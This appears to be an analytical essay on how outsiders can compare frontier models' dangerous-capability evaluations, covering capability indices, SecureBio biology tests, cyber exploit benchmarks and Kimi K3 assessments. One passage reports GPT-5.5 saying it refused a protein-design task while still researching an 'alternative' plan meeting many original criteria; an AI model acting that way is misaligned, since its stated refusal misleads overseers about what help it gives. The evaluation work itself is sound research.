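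The decisive difference between Sol and Astra was that only Astra could complete an attack. Sol found credible flaws in well-protected software and gained partial control in some cases, but it never produced a full working exploit in VulnLMP. Astra did so against a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's later tests. Their ExploitBench scores, 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra, are consistent with that difference, but they don't establish the score at which a model can complete an attack.

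The biology evidence changed too. When OpenAI decided in July that Sol was not Critical, it cited three design tests: capsid packaging, protein binding and DNA design. By September, it had retired the last two because they were flawed. An outsider who correctly predicted a new model's DNA-design score by comparing it with Sol would have predicted a number that OpenAI no longer uses.

Comparisons between companies face a further problem, because each company applies its own thresholds. OpenAI's launch announcement lists Mythos 5.1 at 30.4% on ExploitGym and Sol at 30.3%. OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity, so an outsider has some reason to think that Mythos 5.1 would also rate at least High under OpenAI's framework. Anthropic could rate the model differently under its own thresholds.

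## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

An outsider can't use a single benchmark to compare two models if it is saturated or if the undisclosed model was never tested on it. A possible remedy is to estimate a single ability for each model from all its benchmark results, then compare those estimates. The two models then don't need to have a benchmark in common, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on.

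*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining many benchmarks into one capability scale. Epoch AI developed the method with funding and two co-authors from Google DeepMind, and uses a version of it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public ranking of models. The method is similar to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

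### How the index works

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped logistic curve relates them to the model's score:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better near its difficulty, but over a narrower range of abilities.

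Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that minimised the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so someone has to choose them, as with a thermometer. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

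Epoch AI has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's ability. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about its ability.

### Two models with one benchmark in common

Suppose models A and B have both taken test S. A has also taken X, and B has taken Y. All three tests have a slope of 0.1, and S has a difficulty of 140.

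| Model | Test S | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% | Not taken |
| B | 50% | Not taken | 27% |

B scored 50% on S, which has a difficulty of 140, so B's ability is also 140. A scored 73% on S. With a slope of 0.1, this means A's ability is 10 points above S's difficulty, or 150. A scored 50% on X, so X's difficulty is 150. B scored 27% on Y, which means B's ability is 10 points below Y's difficulty, so Y's difficulty is also 150. X and Y are therefore equally hard, although no model has taken both, and B should score about 27% on X.

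With only these four scores, X and Y add nothing to the comparison between A and B, because only one model took each benchmark and the benchmark's difficulty is estimated from that model's score. The whole 10-point gap therefore depends on S. If B had a smaller token budget than A on S, and would have scored 60% with the same budget, B's ability should be 144.

Results from other models make the estimate more reliable. Suppose dozens of them have scores on all three tests, and those scores put the difficulty of S at 140, X at 150 and Y at 156. B's score on S still implies an ability of 140, but its score on Y now implies 146. The least-squares fit puts B's ability at about 142. This is closer to 140 because the curve for S is steeper at that point, so a given change in ability changes the expected score more. The gap between A and B shrinks to 8 points, and an error in B's score on S affects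 the estimate less.

### From an ability to a private score

An outsider can use the same curve to predict a missing private result. Suppose two models with abilities of 150 and 155 scored 30% and 40% on a private test. The curve through those results has a slope of about 0.088 and a difficulty of 159.6, so a third model with an ability of 158 and an undisclosed score should get about 46%. If its ability could be 5 points higher or lower, the prediction runs from 36% to 57%. Two results are too few to check whether the curve is right. The index improves the estimate of the third model's ability, but it doesn't provide more private results to check the curve against.

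There is some evidence that an ability estimate combining many benchmarks predicts an outside evaluation better than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues compared their estimates with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models with both measures and kept the rest to check it. The combined estimate explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% across 18 individual benchmarks. FrontierMath explained 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a close fit is easy to get with so few.

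Compared with guessing the average for every model, 62% corresponds to a typical error about 38% smaller, and 85% to one about 61% smaller. That's a large improvement, but it comes from models ranging from weak to very strong, not just frontier ones. Time horizons also mostly reflect software work, which the public benchmarks cover well.

Combining benchmarks only partly corrects for differences in test conditions. Errors tend to cancel over many benchmarks if one developer used poor prompts on one test and another had bad luck on a different one, but not if a developer always gives its own models larger budgets. Some of the scores in Epoch AI's data come from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls it "an early attempt" and asks for infrastructure that would make scores comparable.

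Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this could bias the index, but says Epoch also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. The *FAQ* offers no such remedy for developers who train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, and says the index then overestimates what the models can do.

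### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic has adapted the index for its own use as the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. As of April 2026, Anthropic was fitting it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The September card gives these values:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
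| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section on the AECI in that model's card, so these values are probably not the latest.

To calculate the intervals, Anthropic fits the statistical model 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Mythos 5.1 is 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5, but each model's interval is about 10 points wide. The intervals alone can't show how certain that lead is, because dropping a benchmark might raise or lower both models' scores together. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the share of the 100 fits in which Mythos 5.1 came out ahead.

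The intervals may also be too narrow. Any two of the 80% subsets share most of their benchmarks, so their results will be similar. If the estimate behaves roughly like an average over benchmarks, and no subset contains the same benchmark twice, the results vary only about half as much as they would if Anthropic could draw a new set of benchmarks each time. An interval that allowed for the choice of benchmarks might therefore be twice as wide. In April, Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty and said that a different reasonable selection could raise or lower Mythos Preview's value.

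All three intervals extend almost twice as far above the estimate as below it, probably because there are too few hard benchmarks. In April, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's data were easier than Mythos Preview's level. High scores on easy tests can show that a model has reached a certain level, but they hardly limit how far above that level it could be.

A model's AECI can also change without anyone testing it again, because Anthropic refits the whole scale whenever it adds models and benchmarks. Epoch AI's public values shift for the same reason. Anthropic says the changes are well within its error bars, but those error bars are much wider than the gaps between its leading models. An outsider should compare only values from the same fit, and shouldn't treat a number such as 160 as a permanent threshold for danger.

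### Joining the two scales

Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, mainly because only a few evaluations and models connect its internal results with the outside ones. A comparison between a Claude model and an OpenAI model depends on those few links, even though hundreds of benchmarks may support a comparison between two Claude models. If three benchmarks linked the two sets of results with equal weight, and different test conditions shifted one of them by 6 points, every Claude model would move by 2 points relative to every OpenAI model.

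Refitting on subsets wouldn't reliably reveal such a weakness. If just two benchmarks provided the link, a random 80% subset would leave out both only about 4% of the time, or in roughly 4 of the 100 refits. A 95% interval already discards the 5 most extreme refits.

The size of a point may differ too. Epoch AI sets its scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's card mentions only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130, which isn't enough to determine the size of a point, and the card doesn't explain how Anthropic set it. If GPT-5 scored 146 on Anthropic's scale, 16 points there would equal 20 on Epoch AI's, and Mythos 5.1's score of 161.98 would convert to about 170. If GPT-5 scored 154, Mythos 5.1's score would convert to about 157.

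Anthropic and Epoch AI may also use different starting points. Anthropic uses the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI doesn't specify whether it means that release or the October update. In Ho and colleagues' results, the October update is ahead by the equivalent of about 5 points on the public scale. The two organisations use the same curve but may no longer fit it the same way, since Epoch AI uses a Bayesian fit and Anthropic doesn't describe one.

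Anthropic could fix much of this without revealing any test questions. Its fit already produces an AECI for the outside models in its data, which presumably include GPT-5. Publishing those values would let outsiders fit a line to convert between the two scales and judge from the scatter around it how far to trust the conversion. They would also need to know which release and settings each value refers to, because Anthropic counts different configurations of a model separately and uses the best one for its trend.

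A fuller release would include the scores behind the fit and each test's difficulty and slope, with internal benchmarks under labels such as "internal test 17". Outsiders could then remove the linking benchmarks one at a time and see how the comparison changes. Anthropic has already shared much of this kind of material with one outside organisation, METR, which received scores on 212 benchmarks for its review of Mythos 5.1.

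Placing a released model on the public scale is simpler, because Epoch AI can do it without Anthropic's help if the model has enough public scores on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. Joining the scales matters most for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which outsiders can't test.

### What a general score leaves out

Anthropic uses the AECI to track how fast its models are improving, as evidence about automated AI research. It doesn't use the AECI to decide whether a model has reached CB-1 or CB-2, and its own results show why that would be risky. Opus 5 has a higher AECI than Mythos 5, but in its discussion of biological weapons, Anthropic counts Opus 5 among its "weaker models" and says it gave Mythos 5 broader safeguards. An outsider ranking the two by AECI would have reversed that order, though their intervals overlap so much that the ranking would have been weak evidence.

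The mismatch is clearer in cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is barely ahead of Opus 5 on the AECI, yet it does substantially better on almost all the cybersecurity evaluations in the card. It does slightly worse than Opus 5 on CoBench, which tests how well models diagnose faults in Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic suspects this result is partly an artefact of the test, because Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations.

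Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in public results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues don't dispute that one number is too simple, but they chose it because methods of this kind were largely untested. They suggest estimating several abilities per model as a next step.

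*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, estimates four skills instead of a single capability score. When human test-takers were added to the single scale, most people scored almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models did the opposite. A single index ranks benchmarks in only one order of difficulty, so it can't fit both patterns. It would also fail to fit two AI models if one were unusually good at virology and the other at everything else.

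A more basic criticism, which *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes of item response methods in general, is that the result depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data. Ho and colleagues concede a version of this. Because they use a benchmark's average score instead of results for its individual questions, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Using results for each question would avoid this problem, but developers rarely publish them.

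*General capability*, an essay on the lack of a natural scale for AI progress, argues that neither the ECI nor time horizons really measure capability. This is a serious objection to claims about the pace of progress, which require a one-point gain to represent the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale. It matters less for predicting a private score, because the prediction only has to match tested models' results.

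### A scale for cybersecurity, but none for biology

A scale that uses only tests from one field should be a better guide to a specific danger. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes such scales for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, Epoch AI keeps each test's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that field. A model needs at least two such scores. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cybersecurity scale and ran a new joint fit.

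The Cyber ECI is especially relevant to undisclosed results because it includes private tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists among its sources public benchmarks such as Cybench and ExploitGym, OpenAI's internal cyber ranges (simulated networks for a model to attack), and a private web-security test from the company XBOW. Fitting a private test gives it a difficulty and a slope, so the curve gives an expected score for models that have never taken it. An outsider could use this to estimate how Mythos Preview would have done on OpenAI's ranges. The estimate would assume that a Claude model and an OpenAI model with equal Cyber ECIs would do equally well there, which nobody outside the companies can check.

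Epoch AI used the scale in June 2026 to investigate whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. It found that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, which may help explain why some people saw little difference between the two models. Several benchmarks in early comparisons were also close to saturation, and the gap became visible once ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available.

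The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measures cybersecurity progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In February it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and it later found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. Its results agree with the Cyber ECI, which is encouraging, but the two measures are not fully independent because the Cyber ECI includes some of AISI's tests.

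Building the Cyber ECI required judgements that can affect a model's position on the scale. ExploitGym's makers estimated that 60% to 70% of its flaws could be exploited, so Epoch AI treats 65% as a perfect score. Epoch AI says the results barely change with any maximum of 50% or more. Outsiders can't run this kind of check on the AECI.

The Cyber ECI also mostly measures how well models exploit flaws they have been told about. Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in that ability. OpenAI's Critical threshold involves both finding and exploiting flaws, so a high Cyber ECI could support only part of the case that a model has reached it.

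None of Epoch AI's published versions of the ECI covers biology. Someone could build one like the Cyber ECI by adding the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's other tests and LABBench2 to a joint fit. They would have to treat the multiple-choice and open-ended forms of ProtocolQA as separate benchmarks, and would need models from several developers with scores on at least two of the tests. The scale would still be weak evidence about whether a model had reached the Critical or CB-2 threshold unless the companies also contributed scores from the private tests they tie to those thresholds.

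## Independent testing of many models under the same conditions

A combined scale still depends on the test conditions behind every score it uses. A more direct remedy is for one outside organization to run the same test on many models, with the same software and scoring rule. Outsiders then don't have to work out from system cards whether two scores are comparable, though they still have to determine whether the shared test predicts results on the private one.

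The main example in biology is SecureBio, which runs its own tests on models from many developers and publishes the scores on a dashboard. Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on this work, that each test measures one specific capability, and a set of tests covers the capabilities a particular route to harm would require.

### SecureBio's scores for four OpenAI models

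SecureBio had access to two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, before the model's release. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biology requests. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on the newer checkpoint at a very high reasoning setting and asked it each VCT question at least ten times.

The checkpoint scored 52.0% on the VCT and did not refuse any questions. It outscored every other model SecureBio had tested, including leading closed models and open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. It also outscored every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before.

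SecureBio reports the score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that small must cover only variation between repeated runs, not the much larger uncertainty from the choice of questions.

Three later models extend the series. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a launch candidate and a "railfree" (helpful-only) variant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra summarises SecureBio's results for that model, and SecureBio published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on December 2. The scores generally exclude questions the model refused.

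| Model | VCT | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | World-Class Bio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April checkpoint | 52.0% | 64.7% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 54% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% | 65.9% | 61.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 61% | Slightly above GPT-6 Astra | Below GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's models scored higher on the VCT with each release, but two other tests did not show the same steady improvement. Scores on the pathogen test, which SecureBio modelled on the VCT, barely changed. Scores on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 written-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, rose sharply and then fell twice. SecureBio thinks GPT-6.2 Astra brought mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability.

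This weakens the case for inferring private scores from public ones. All three tests cover biology and come from the same organisation, yet VCT scores didn't reliably predict even the direction of change on the other two. There is little reason to expect them to predict results on a developer's private test any better, at least for models this close together.

The same tester's scores for the same model can change between reports. In SecureBio's report on Sol, the model scored 68% on World-Class Bio, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's April checkpoint had scored 53.2%, with a margin of 0.6. A later version of the model or different software could account for the six-point difference, but comparing Sol's score with the April figure would exaggerate Sol's improvement.

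### One model tested inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the VCT on GPT-6 Astra, so their scores show how much two careful testers' results can differ for the same model. With refusals excluded, the model scored about 60.2% in OpenAI's test and 57.8% in SecureBio's, a difference of about 2.4 points.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's 55.78%, which counts refusals as wrong, equals 179.6 correct answers out of 322. The VCT gives no partial credit, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. Five is the smallest number of complete runs that fits both this figure and the one that counts refusals as right. If Astra's answers varied between runs about as much as GPT-5.5's appear to have, a five-run average and a ten-run average would typically differ by around half a percentage point.

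The two organisations probably didn't test the same version of Astra. SecureBio's score comes from a pre-release checkpoint that still had its safety training, and OpenAI may have used a later one. No tester has published scores for both versions, so the size of the effect on the scores is unknown.

Refusals could explain part of the gap. In OpenAI's runs, Astra refused about 7% of the questions and got 60% of the others right. If SecureBio's checkpoint answered every question, as GPT-5.5's had, and otherwise performed identically, it would have needed to get only about 28% of the extra questions right to score 57.8%. The refused questions would therefore have to be much harder than average to explain the whole gap. OpenAI and SecureBio may also classify refusals differently. In the earlier example, where some of OpenAI's "safe completions" earned credit, OpenAI's score with refusals excluded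 was 59.0%, which would cut the gap in half.

The remaining candidates are the software, the reasoning setting and any tools. SecureBio's latest report suggests that such differences are big enough to explain the gap. SecureBio tested four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying checkpoint but different safeguards, and they scored between about 59% and 62% on the VCT. Those scores also exclude refusals and come from at least ten runs. Since variants of one checkpoint can differ by about three points, a gap of 2.4 points between two organisations doesn't need a special explanation.

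Outside scores should be compared only with other outside scores. SecureBio's chart makes this possible for the newest models. It places Claude Opus 5.5 beside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, and neither is clearly ahead given the spread among the GPT-6.2 variants.

### What the same software leaves unequal

Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but that score is almost worthless as a measure of what it could do on the whole test. A model that refuses exactly 90% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97% if it had answered them all.

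Less extreme refusal rates also distort the ranking. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7% on the questions it answered, but it refused 35% of the same test. If it scored only just above 64.7% on those questions, its score on the whole test could be as low as about 42%. SecureBio marks such results as uncertain on its charts.

A better comparison would use only the questions that both models answered. Outsiders can't make that comparison because SecureBio publishes summary statistics instead of results for each question. It does this so that developers can't train towards particular questions. But SecureBio could publish the two models' scores on their shared questions without revealing which questions those were.

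That would still leave out the questions a model refuses, which may matter most for safety. Only a version without safety training can answer those. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol a task on evading the screening of DNA orders, the launch candidate refused, but the railfree variant set a new record. A tester with access only to the launch candidate would have had no score for that task.

Refusals create an imbalance between closed and open-weight models. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models ten times each on three laboratory-related tasks, using one scaffold. On the screening task, the most sensitive of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time, while two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, rarely refused. The study therefore measured the open-weight models' ability on this task but not that of the three leading closed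 models. Anthropic and OpenAI can fill this gap internally by testing helpful-only versions of their models.

Some responses are also hard to classify as refusals or answers. In every run of one protein-design planning task, GPT-5.5 said it was refusing, but it then often researched an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. Excluding refusals leaves no runs to score, even though the model's raw score was above zero. On the screening task, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 typically submitted a partly correct answer even after refusing, so excluding refusals would miss that help too.

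Even models tested with the same software are not always tested under the same conditions. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's refusals with OpenAI's filters switched off, but it had tested GPT-5.4 with them on. The refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. GPT-5.4 refused more of the harmful prompts, but SecureBio drew no conclusion from this because the filters could have been responsible. The same problem can arise whenever a tester compares a model it received privately with a competitor's model it could reach only through the public service.

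Testing every model with the same settings and scaffold may still favour one developer, because a change of scaffold can help one model far more than another. Letting each developer recommend its own setup avoids this but makes the conditions less uniform. SecureBio takes suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance from its models, but decides on the methods itself. For Sol, it plotted results with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and reported scores without Codex separately. Publishing both sets of results is probably the best compromise, especially if the tester does so for every company's models.

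Finally, SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which follows models from ten developers, finds that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most results were steady between October 6 and November 5, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. If SecureBio had tested that model in October and a competitor in November, readers might have mistaken a change in refusals for a difference between companies.

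### Kimi K3, an open-weight model without a determination

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. The company doesn't appear to have published a threshold determination for the model, so outside tests are the main evidence of how dangerous K3 might be.

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), jointly tested K3's cybersecurity skills on simulated network attacks and on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

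The evidence supports ranking K3, as of July, ahead of earlier open-weight models at this kind of task and well behind the American leaders. ExploitBench has only 41 flaws, so the choice of flaws could give K3's score a standard error of up to about 7 points, and a better scaffold might raise the score further. Neither is likely to close the 44-point gap. K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks in June.

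Turning that rank into a threshold is much harder. The US models in the comparison are unnamed, so an outsider can't look up their determinations. Even if the names were public, the average of the best models would be the wrong reference point for OpenAI's High level. A score from the same two institutes for a weaker model rated High, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, would be more useful.

The result is stronger evidence about the Critical level. K3 trailed the leading models by a wide margin, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical at the time, so K3 had probably not reached that level. The result doesn't rule it out, because 32.2% is a lower bound on what K3 can do. The institutes called their assessment preliminary, and once the weights are public, anyone can build better tools for the model or train it further.

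A newer AISI test clearly separates OpenAI's High and Critical models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers reviewed its security and planted no deliberate way in. AISI ran three OpenAI models on it with their cybersecurity safeguards disabled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests and that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, completed none.

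The difference between GPT-6 Astra, which completed 11 of 11 tests, and Sol, which completed 0 of 12, is more than luck. If the tests were independent attempts with a constant chance of success, these results would imply a success rate of at least 76% for GPT-6 Astra and at most 22% for Sol (both at 95% confidence). If an undisclosed model completed most of the tests under the same conditions, its results would be much closer to those of OpenAI's Critical models than to Sol's. That would be a strong reason to ask whether it should also be rated Critical, although OpenAI based its own judgement on other evidence.

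Running K3 on Zero Energy would probably be less informative. Sol, a High model, failed every test, and a model well below High would too, so a zero would not show whether K3 is at High or well below it.

There is even less evidence about K3's ability in biology. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, did better than the median human expert on all three tasks in the study by Liu and colleagues. K2.5 rarely refused, so its scores are a lower bound that is closer to its real ability than the closed models' scores are to theirs. K3 may well be at least as good, but being in the same model family is weaker evidence than a test of K3 itself.

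CAISI's general evaluations don't fill that gap. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that an earlier Kimi model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026, another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had overtaken the Kimi line. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI placed it about eight months behind the American frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas, and DeepSeek's model scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 200 points above Kimi K2.5.

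Unlike the K3 assessment, the DeepSeek evaluation names a model that outsiders can look up. But a match with GPT-5 across five areas has the same weakness as a match on the Epoch Capabilities Index, since two models with equal overall scores can still differ greatly in virology or hacking.

K3's scores may not apply to its successor either. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured the new model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot announced the model on October 24 and promised the weights by November 4, so until then nobody outside the company could check its figures. A low score for a model like this needs careful interpretation, because further training by someone else might restore the lost skill, and anyone who downloaded the original K3 should still have it without the reduction.

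### Access terms and models that stay inside

An outside tester can download a Moonshot model, run it, remove its refusals and publish the results without Moonshot's permission. Before a closed model is released, its developer decides who can test it, which versions they receive and for how long. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, during which three of its scientists also questioned it by hand for about 22 hours.

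SecureBio has published the terms it works under. They build on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. It asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received. It sometimes takes money from developers to cover its costs, but never on condition of a particular result. Developers see its reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio itself withholds material that could help someone cause harm.

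METR (2026) accepted tighter terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published. In return, METR received generous access, including a helpful-only version of the model, its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR rightly discloses this arrangement at the top of its report. But if a developer can block publication, outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means that nobody tested the model or that the developer didn't like the result.

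Even a tester with strong terms depends on developers for its next invitation. SecureBio's rules protect each report from interference, but they can't oblige a company to invite SecureBio back. A public body with a legal right of access wouldn't depend on invitations, at least in countries that grant that right.

Developers also choose different testers. xAI names LatchBio as an outside evaluator of the biological abilities of its Grok models. If LatchBio and SecureBio used different tests, or the same test with different software, their scores would be no easier to compare than two developers' own scores. The advantage of independent testing comes more from using the same tester for many models than from the tester's independence.

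Models that are never released are the hardest case for independent testing, though there is no technical obstacle to testing them, since every model SecureBio tests before release is internal at the time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later, 18 days before OpenAI released the model. The findings became public on December 2, about two weeks after the release.

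If a model is never released, there may be no such date. SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the developer's, where disclosure is appropriate, and a company that keeps a model to itself may never publish one. Until someone publishes a report, outsiders have only what the developer chooses to announce. They were in roughly this position with Astra for the two days between OpenAI's Critical determination and its system card. Anthropic has announced less about Model 2. The improvement it reported on internal tasks suggests that Model 2 ranks above its predecessors in coding and similar work, but supports no conclusion about biology.

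Anthropic could change that without revealing any questions or giving the public access to the model. SecureBio would need helpful-only versions of Model 2 and Mythos 5.1, which it would test in the same week with the same software, and permission to publish both models' scores. If Model 2 scored as high as Mythos 5.1 or higher on several biology tests, outsiders would have good reason to think it needed at least the CB-1 safeguards that Anthropic applies to Mythos 5.1. They still couldn't tell whether Model 2 had reached CB-2, because Anthropic ties none of the shared tests to that threshold.
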